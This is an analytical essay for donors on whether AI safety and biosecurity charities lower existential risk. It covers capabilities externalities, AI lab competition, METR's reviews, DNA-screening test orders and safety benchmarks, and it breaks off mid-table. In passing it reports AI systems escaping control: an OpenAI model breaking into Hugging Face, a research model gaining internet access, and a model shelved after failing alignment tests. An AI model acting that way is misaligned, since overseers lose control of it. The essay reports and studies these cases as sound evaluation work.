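For a charity that works on AI, the possible harm that deserves most of a donor's time is that its work could make AI systems more powerful or bring them sooner, which people in the field call a capabilities externality. This worry is unusually serious for AI because some of the people who first warned about it also helped start, fund and staff the companies that now build it. Schmied doesn't believe AI safety work has done net harm so far, but puts the chance that it has done net good at only about 60%, and holds that estimate loosely.

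### The founding of the AI companies

Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that SI ran. Thiel, one of SI's main donors, invested in DeepMind, and so did Jaan Tallinn. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then set out to build a superintelligent machine and control as much of it as possible. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's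 board. Open Philanthropy expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership rather than from what the money would buy.

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million.

None of this shows how much sooner powerful AI arrived. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, so the company would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy's grant. DeepMind's early money was harder to replace, because few investors in 2010 wanted to pay for AGI. But Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Powerful AI would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps a few years later.

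Getting advanced AI earlier might not raise the risk. Chips keep getting cheaper, so companies that started building large language models later could have scaled them up faster, with less time to notice problems. Altman argued similarly in 2023 that an early but gradual arrival was the safest course. But the race between the companies is one reason chipmakers invested so much, so without it the chips would have been worse. I know of no good estimate of either effect.

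The founders were in effect betting that having safety-minded people at a leading company would lower the risk by at least as much as speeding up AI raised it. If they brought powerful AI forward by two years, and each extra year of preparation would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, their presence would have to lower it by at least one percentage point to make up for the lost time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the hoped-for benefit as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei thinks staying out would simply leave AI to authoritarian powers or deprive people of its benefits.

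Amodei offers some evidence for this race. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practices. But thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which induces others to do the same. Amodei's report is evidence only about the race to adopt good practices, and he has more reason than anyone to believe in that race.

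In 2026, a commenter on Asya Bergal's essay about bringing people into AI safety argued that if these three companies count as results of such work, it has probably done strong net harm to date. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, found that plausible but not obvious. He thought that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with its long public record of concern and with building a community that people now turn to for help in understanding AI. Another reply was that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding of them.

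This is a fair defence of the movement as a whole, but funders could always choose which parts of it to support. SI was warning about AI for years before DeepMind existed, so donors could have funded the warnings and the research without backing any company. A grant to OpenAI needs its own justification, such as better decisions by OpenAI's board.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of a capabilities externality. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model is trained to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, hoping to teach AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI found that its raters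 preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. It used the method in ChatGPT later that year.

Critics, including Habryka, argued that RLHF helped make ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and a race between companies. Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay, arguing that researchers had to get the simplest method working before they could study how it fails and develop better ones. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that cruder methods, such as training on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well at the time. In his view, holding RLHF back would only have hidden how capable the models were until someone else found out, making later progress more abrupt.

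Christiano is probably right that companies would have started training models on human feedback without the safety researchers, since a company selling a chatbot has good reason to ask people which answers they like. But if so, the researchers deserve less credit as well as less blame. If OpenAI's product team would have done the same thing a year later, the research made models better behaved a year earlier, but also sped up AI progress during that year. Most of the researchers worked for companies, so charities deserve only a small share of the credit or blame.

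Some people now have the same worry about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, because understanding a model may help someone build a better one. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by someone who helped design the companies' voluntary safety policies, neither ambitious interpretability research nor its main rivals have produced major results. That is disappointing, but it also limits the possible harm, because companies are unlikely to have learned much about improving models from research that has revealed little about how they work.

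Tests for dangerous abilities raise a more practical problem, because developers can train a model to do better on any test they can see. For example, a charity that tests whether AI can do AI research might help companies improve that ability. The charity can reduce this danger by keeping the questions secret.

Training programmes could increase risk if their graduates go on to make AI more capable. According to career data from MATS, eight of its alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If all of them took those jobs because of MATS, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities researcher adds more than eight times as much risk as one safety researcher removes. If half of the safety researchers would have had such jobs anyway, the threshold falls to four times. A commenter with access to the MATS figures guessed that a typical safety researcher offsets the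 risk added by about 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10, mainly because far fewer people work on safety. If either guess is right, MATS removes much more risk than it adds.

The label "safety job" is the weak point, because someone who makes a company's model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. A donor would learn more from what the alumni work on than from their job titles.

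### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that safety measures could increase the danger even if they taught companies nothing. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a possible death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

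- **Certain Failure:** AI will at some point have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting Worse:** you should expect the first failure to leave the world in a worse state if AI is more powerful by then.
- **Comparison:** you should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
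- **Common Decency:** if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

If all four are true, people should stop providing such measures. Hardly anyone will want to reject Common Decency, so the dispute is about the other three.

Optimists reject Certain Failure because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices (bottlenecking). Second, safety requires near-perfect precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage, so safety keeps getting harder to achieve (the perfection barrier). Third, even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period is enough for a disaster.

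These are good reasons to expect some failures, but not to be certain of one. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that human fallibility keeps the yearly chance above some minimum. But even if the chance in this example stops falling at 0.1% a year, the chance of a century without a failure is about 74%. Certain Failure is most convincing over thousands of years, much longer than most people have in mind when they compare safety measures.

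People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, which would make Getting Worse false. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, just as it is harder to cancel the ripples in a pond than to throw the rock that makes them. Mitigation can also delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures both delay failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so providing them could be a great idea. This concession is large because watching AI agents for bad behaviour and cutting off their access when they misbehave is much more like a handle than like chalk.

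Cappelen and colleagues consider a reply they call holism, the view that people should look at the whole future instead of the first failure. Humanity might learn more from a serious failure than from a small one, AI's benefits might outweigh a final disaster, or the disaster might be inevitable. To illustrate the last possibility, they imagine a terrorist who will destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, because it now falls on the town, but saving it is still obviously right. They answer that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that losing the village might scare the town into protecting itself. They also suggest that AI which seems safe will attract more money and so bring the final disaster sooner.

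They present holism as an objection to Comparison. It is a stronger objection to Getting Worse, since a holist can agree that safety measures make the first failure bigger and still deny that this makes the world worse. The claim about AI's benefits is irrelevant to existential risk, but the possibility of learning from failure is relevant and can support either side of the argument.

Suppose weak AI comes first and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that humanity survives. After such a disaster, there is a 40% chance that governments ban stronger AI. If there is no ban, companies build strong AI, which has a 30% chance of ending humanity. The table compares this case with two kinds of safety work.

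| | Weak AI causes a disaster | Companies build strong AI | Strong AI fails | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 50% | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Safety work that helps only with weak AI | 25% | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Safety work that helps with both | 25% | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The second row is the case of the climber's chalk, where safety work prevents a disaster that might have made governments act, and so raises existential risk by three percentage points. In this example, safety work lowers the risk overall if it cuts the failure rate of strong AI from 30% to below about 26.7%. A donor can therefore ask whether a safety technique will still work on much more capable systems.

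The comparison with chalk also fails for some of the most important safety proposals. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that they had overlooked pausing, which keeps AI weaker for longer. Tests that reveal a fault also differ from chalk, because they can alarm governments before anyone dies. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No deaths are known to have resulted, but companies and their staff responded by slowing down or calling for a slowdown. This suggests people can learn from failures that kill far fewer than 10,000 people.

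### When only cautious companies listen

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum essay, attributes the possible increase to competition among AI companies. P(doom) is slang for the chance of an AI catastrophe. The essay starts from four premises. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster. Cautious companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of safety researchers' recommendations than reckless ones will.

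If researchers keep finding new safeguards and no government enforces them, cautious companies slow down and investors move to reckless ones, which then take the lead. According to the essay, this is worse than having weak safety research, because cautious companies would then stay close enough to win with a lucky breakthrough. The essay's preferred future has both strong research and strong policy, so that every company has to pass the same tests.

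For example, say that a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to build superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if the cautious one does and 30% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 20%. Safety research then halves the cautious company's figure to 5%, but the cost of using it cuts that company's chance of winning to 30%. The risk becomes

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

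so the research has done harm, even though it works. If the cautious company's chance of winning had fallen only to 45%, the risk would have dropped to 18.75%.

The premise that the leading company speeds up is plausible because AI now does much of the work of improving AI, and it is reasonable to think that recklessness is dangerous. The essay says its weakest premise may be that caution slows companies down, and recent events support that doubt. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that two nonprofits graded AI companies that year on their preparations for catastrophic risks, and that Anthropic came top in both, though with only a C+ and 35 out of 100. Anthropic has since taken the lead in AI, which is one reason Schmied left this worry off the main list of harms.

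However, Anthropic may have kept up partly by becoming less cautious. *Have we already lost?* notes that Anthropic's safety policy is now much less strict than the original outline, and that most other companies' policies were never as strict. This supports the premise about uneven adoption, and suggests that competition can weaken a cautious company's standards instead of making it lose.

Adoption isn't always uneven, though, because a rival can copy a safeguard if it is useful or if refusing would look bad. Companies adopted RLHF widely because it made their products better. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

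This also means that the arguments about competition and capabilities externalities mostly apply to different research, so it would be a mistake to count both harms in full against the same project. Reckless companies will adopt a technique that improves their products, but it may speed up AI. A technique that only costs money will hardly speed up AI, though cautious companies may be the only ones to adopt it.

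### What the field has to show for its work

The argument that AI safety work has lowered the risk starts with the techniques it has produced. RLHF and its successors make today's models more helpful and less willing to assist with crimes, and interpretability gives researchers some ability to look for hidden problems. These are intermediate outcomes, and the table above shows why such outcomes aren't enough. The techniques lower existential risk only if they, or something people learn from them, will work on far more capable systems.

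The field has also trained people to find problems and built institutions where they can work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, it is funded by donations and takes no pay for its work, though companies give it free access to their models. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that models that automate research pose very low catastrophic risk. METR (2026) also wrote a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

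METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding may apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup and notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Outsiders would still know much less about this without METR, a charity, because nearly all such information had previously come from the companies.

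Knowing about a problem doesn't fix it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring to bank regulation, because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties and METR can't. The companies' own staff have a similar problem. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

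Policy work could supply the missing penalties. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. But it is easy for a lawmaker to back a campaign, and the letter asked only for preparations, so these are signs of influence but not yet of lower risk.

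People who know the field well mostly think AI safety work has done good. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Bergal that efforts to get people thinking carefully about powerful AI had gone quite well and probably left the world in a much better position. Bergal thinks charities working on global catastrophic risks have been very positive on net, even counting large negatives such as the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor convicted of fraud. Shlegeris and Bergal both have careers in the field, so their agreement is weak evidence. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller disagreed, though he offered no more data than they did. In a comment on Schmied's list, he wrote that companies such as Anthropic recruit naive young people for "safety work" that amounts to little more than public relations.

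### The evidence from 2026

In October 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

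This counts against the claim that alignment techniques have already made AI safe. If the main protection is that models can't yet do enough damage, it will disappear as they improve, and METR found in its next report that they were improving twice as fast as before. Any charity that sped up AI has also been weakening that protection. But the review doesn't show that alignment research is useless, because a technique that matters little for weak models can matter a lot for strong ones. A charity wrote the review, and in doing so gave the public a more accurate picture of the danger than the company had given.

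The companies' decisions to slow down are weaker evidence about charities. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

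Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project, a charity, had written about such waiting periods before Amodei proposed them, so it may have influenced the company, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

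Even two or three extra days of preparation could be valuable. If a full year would lower existential risk by one percentage point, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.7 basis points, more than five times as much as the DNA-screening charity achieved. This assumes people use the days to make AI safer. The 0.7 basis points are the value of Anthropic's decision, so a charity whose advocacy made that decision 5% more likely would deserve credit for about 0.03 basis points.

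OpenAI's pauses mostly followed accidents. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI would probably have reacted to these frightening incidents even if no AI safety charity had existed, though perhaps less quickly.

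OpenAI's shelved release is better evidence for the field, because a test changed what the company did before the public used the model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Charities helped to develop tests of this kind, and Marius Hobbhahn says he started Apollo Research because nobody was testing models for deception. But OpenAI's own staff made the decision, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A shelved model also stays inside the company, where it can still escape human control or help to build the next model.

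Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of ad hoc decisions. Charities still have plenty to do here, because a company can't credibly verify its own restraint.

### Why the field's record doesn't settle the next project

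Overall, this evidence makes a figure like Schmied's 60% reasonable for the field as a whole. The largest possible harm is that safety advocates helped bring about powerful AI sooner, and the largest possible benefit is that more people can now notice the danger and act on it. Both depend on what would have happened over more than 15 years without the field's work, so they will probably stay uncertain.

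A donor choosing a project needs to know how that project would affect the risk, which can differ from the effect of the field as a whole. If 70 of a field's 100 projects each lowered existential risk by 0.5 basis points, 29 did nothing, and one helped to start an AI company and raised the risk by 50 basis points, the field would have raised the risk by 15 basis points, even though most of its projects lowered it. Another project like the 70 would still be worth funding, but their success wouldn't be a reason to fund another AI company.

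The past is also a poor guide because circumstances have changed. In 2010, when hardly anyone would fund AGI, an introduction to one investor could matter a great deal. A similar introduction would speed up AI development much less now that AI companies can raise enormous sums without help from charities. Advocacy may have become more effective, since governments and company staff are paying more attention to the danger than they were.

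Habryka believes that some efforts to bring people into the field are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a project puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, rather than where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. This test would count against some useful safety jobs at AI companies, but it distinguishes between projects that a verdict on the whole field would group together.

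For example, suppose two groups each ask a donor for $200,000. One wants to check whether AI companies' monitoring systems catch agents that misbehave. This would hardly make AI more capable. The main danger is that a passing grade would reassure people too much, so the donor should ask how often the check would miss a real fault. The other group wants to train engineers, most of whom will look for jobs at AI companies. Whether that lowers the risk depends on which teams hire them and what they would have done otherwise, and the donor can learn a lot about both by calling last year's graduates.

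## Finding evidence when the outcome cannot be observed

No existential catastrophe has happened so far, so we can learn very little about any charity from the most direct evidence, the number of catastrophes. People who graduated from a charity's training program last year can tell a donor where they work, but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

### Why survival proves little

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.20% a year, and a charity's work lowers it to 0.19%. A researcher with an unlimited supply of worlds could give the charity to half of them and count the catastrophes in each group. By the usual standards, the researcher would accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of world-years needed in each group is

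(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0020 × 0.9980 + 0.0019 × 0.9981) / 0.0001² ≈ 3 million

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match those two standards. In that time the researcher should see about 6,100 catastrophes without the charity and 5,800 with it. Luck alone typically shifts the gap by about 110, so a gap of 300 is just large enough to stand out. We have one world. Even a charity that halved the risk, from 0.2% to 0.1%, would need about 23,500 world-years in each group, which is several times as long as people have been writing.

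Our one world is also a biased sample, because nobody is left to study a history that ended in extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was. In its example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Only 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of the worlds that still have people in them have had an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the factor is infinite, so Ćirković and colleagues put no confidence in historical estimates of their probability.

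Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see too few eruptions. But worlds with frequent deadly eruptions rarely have survivors, so being alive is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel. For example, take a species that has lived through 11 periods with one eruption. If *P* is the chance of an eruption in each period and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the probability of that history is proportional to

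*P* × (1 − *P*)¹⁰ × *Q*

*Q* doesn't depend on *P*, so it cancels out when the survivors compare different values of *P*, and they can trust their records. Their history is about 72 times as likely if *P* is one in 11 as if it is one half.

Our survival so far seems to be evidence against very high estimates of the risk. The opposing view is that we would see a history of survival however high the risk was, just as a net with six-inch holes catches no small fish however many there are. Thomas replies that if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. Similarly, whether we are here at all depends on how dangerous the past was, so our being here is evidence about that danger.

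Humanity's survival so far doesn't help a donor much, though. The chance of getting through the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons was 85% if the risk was 0.2% a year, and 20% if it was 2%, so survival favours the lower figure by about 4.3 to 1. But for a donor asking whether a charity cut the annual risk from 0.20% to 0.19%, survival favours the lower figure by only 1.008 to 1. If Thomas is wrong, we lose the first comparison as evidence, but the second is too weak to help the donor either way.

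### Choosing what to measure instead

Donors have to look at intermediate outcomes, which come earlier in the causal chain. Poor measures are easy to find. A good one is a step in that chain, changes when the risk changes, and is hard to improve without lowering the risk.

The share of companies that screen their DNA orders is on the chain, unlike attendance at a webinar on screening, but it doesn't always move with the risk. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from an American think tank, describes a model in which doubling that share from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because a determined attacker can still order from a company that doesn't screen. Protection improves quickly only after the share passes 50% to 60%, so a charity could report an impressive increase in screening while hardly reducing the risk.

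A charity could also increase screening coverage in a way that helps attackers. Publishing a list of companies that screen would give other companies a commercial reason to start screening, but IFP opposes this because attackers could use the list to avoid the companies on it.

The unit used to measure screening coverage also matters. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, already handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Anyone measuring coverage by volume could have claimed success years ago, even though an attacker may need only one company with poor screening.

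### The argument over whether evaluation is possible

In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee🔹 (2023) asked EA Forum readers why nobody rates charities that work on the long-term future the way GiveWell rates global health charities. One commenter, CEvans, answered that this work has no concrete feedback loops. In CEvans's view, nobody can objectively measure how much a charity has reduced existential risk, so the best donors can do is judge its track record and the quality of its reasoning.

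Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, thought this was much too strong. His team can't check whether it has averted extinction, but it can check earlier steps. It can measure how much of a virus turns up in its genetic sequencing data when a certain share of people carry it, and how well it recognises known pathogens. It can also test whether it still finds those pathogens without using what it knows about them, as it would have to with a new one.

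CEvans conceded that biosecurity might be unusually easy to test, but objected that Kaufman's questions were several steps away from the risk. Someone would still have to estimate whether the next catastrophic pandemic will come from a known pathogen, whether better identification will catch a threat that others would miss, how much early warning reduces the danger, and how large the danger is. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 81, however carefully Kaufman's team ran its tests.

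Stuart Buck was more pessimistic. He pointed out that experts in medicine and education have sometimes done harm while believing they were doing good, even though they could observe the results of their work. He expected this problem to be worse where results cannot be observed. David Mathers replied that global health has similar gaps in evidence. Deworming treatment clears worm infections, but researchers still disagree about whether it makes people better off later in life.

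CEvans is right that Kaufman's tests can't rank charities by how much they reduce risk, but a donor can still use them to rule out a team that fails. A system that can't find known viruses won't give early warning of a new one, so the donor could stop there without answering any of CEvans's four questions. Passing the tests only means that the rest of the chain is worth examining.

### Test orders to DNA companies

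Companies that make DNA are unusually well suited to this kind of test, because a researcher can send them an order that they ought to refuse. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt reports that 36 of 38 companies shipped his laboratory material from the 1918 influenza virus, including companies that check their orders. UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, notes that the results apply to screening practices in October 2023.

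Two refusals out of 38 is about 5%. If the 38 were a random sample of the world's companies, the true refusal rate would probably be between 1% and 18%. This estimate is rough, but far better than any we could get from the history of extinction. If refusals later rose to 28%, a second test of 38 companies would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Critics disputed the laboratory's methods. According to IFP, several non-public studies, designed with a lot of help from industry and government, have since supported the general conclusion that screening is inadequate against a determined attacker. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology consortium EBRC, describes further tests, planned for 2024 and 2025, that would vary the type of customer and the danger of the sequence. EBRC intended to consult the companies about the design,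 which makes it harder for them to dismiss a bad result but could also help them prepare for the tests.

The grantmaker Sentinel Bio supported EBRC's tests and says it published the strategy that appeared with IFP, so it is partly checking its own programme. The testers could make their private results easier to trust by publishing the totals without naming companies, since the names would help attackers.

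Donors can judge these totals against IFP's target for 2030, which is for 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that means 90% of the providers that screen, and 80% of providers screen, an attacker who picked a provider at random would fail 72% of the time.

Screening may also deter some people from ever placing an order because they fear an investigation, and test orders can't measure that. IFP compares this effect to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one. That is hard to reconcile with IFP's own model, in which 10% or 20% coverage achieves almost nothing. The difference is probably that a car thief has to succeed repeatedly, and one tracked car can expose a whole gang, whereas someone who wants to start a pandemic has to succeed only once.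 Donors should therefore be wary of crediting screening with much deterrence until coverage is high.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcomed the new US screening policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio as a big step towards the 2030 target. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy applies to federally funded science and that Congress would have to cover the rest. Gammack, who works in the industry, calls for the same in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, because companies that skip screening can take business from those that screen.

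Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the policy may lead foreign companies it does not directly cover to start screening so they can keep selling to Americans. IFP found a German company that had already done something similar because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants.

This gives evaluators a good opportunity to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They could send test orders before and after it takes effect, both to companies that sell mainly to federally funded laboratories and to companies that don't. If refusals rose from 5% to 60% in the first group and from 5% to 15% in the second, the policy probably caused about 45 points of the first group's 55-point rise. A charity that had campaigned for the policy would then have to show what it contributed.

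Even a good result might not last. Monrad and colleagues say they have already changed their strategy because of new laboratory techniques and AI agents. They also say that screening might become less robust than they hoped, and that they would then give it lower priority. A refusal rate of 90% in 2030 could therefore provide less protection than the same rate in 2026. The tests need to be updated as attackers become more capable, and the donor needs to keep checking that screening still blocks the dangerous route.

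### Mirror life

Nobody can run a test like this for mirror life, which doesn't exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and asked scientists not to try without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for it.

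Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project. That is better evidence than a signature on a letter, because it required a sacrifice. In 2025 a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, helped bring scientists together in Paris and Manchester to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. None of this binds a government or a research funder.

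The scientists also disagreed about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome would make these proteins easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. A donor should check whether a pledge rules out mirror ribosomes or only mirror bacteria, because a laboratory can promise never to make a mirror bacterium and still develop most of the parts.

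The absence of mirror bacteria in 2026 isn't evidence that the warning worked, because the scientists who issued it didn't expect any before the mid-2030s. It is more useful to look at which laboratories have stopped trying to make them. If ten laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of making a mirror bacterium by 2045, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. If seven gave up, it would fall to about 14%. But if one rich laboratory accounted for nearly all of the 40%, pledges from the other nine would change almost nothing. An evaluator could list the laboratories able to do the work and check each year what they publish, what grants they receive, and whether the grant terms ban it.

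### AI companies' safety policies

AI companies have also made promises, and there has been more time to see what happened to those. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a set of rules for testing its most advanced models for dangerous abilities and for holding back if its safeguards weren't good enough. METR had helped develop the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies by May 2024. That month, 16 companies meeting in Seoul agreed to publish such policies, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. By early 2025, 12 companies had published one.

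A charity that had promoted these policies could have reported a great success. Adoption was on the causal chain, easy to count, and rising fast. But adopting the policies required little at the time, because most of the rules applied to models that didn't exist yet.

The companies did keep some promises when those models arrived. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger protection against misuse, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI added safeguards for similar reasons that July, and in 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

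But the companies could also change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace. That may be true, but the danger of competition was well known when Anthropic made the promise.

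A company may have a good reason to change a rule, such as finding that it is burdensome and prevents nothing. An evaluator can ask whether the company changed the rule before or after it became inconvenient, and whether anything replaced it. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published promise can now have legal consequences. However, the companies still write most of the promises themselves.

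Donors should have counted the times a company delayed a release, restricted a model or spent a lot of money because of a rule it would have preferred to ignore, rather than the number of companies with a policy. Suppose a policy would lower existential risk by ten basis points if the company obeyed it, but there is only a 20% chance that the company will obey once doing so becomes expensive. The expected reduction is two basis points, but the count of policies is the same whether or not the company obeys.

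### Safety benchmarks

These policies rely on tests, many of which charities develop. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether better scores on safety benchmarks mean that models are becoming safer or only more capable.

They gathered the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined them into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where higher always means safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

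| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
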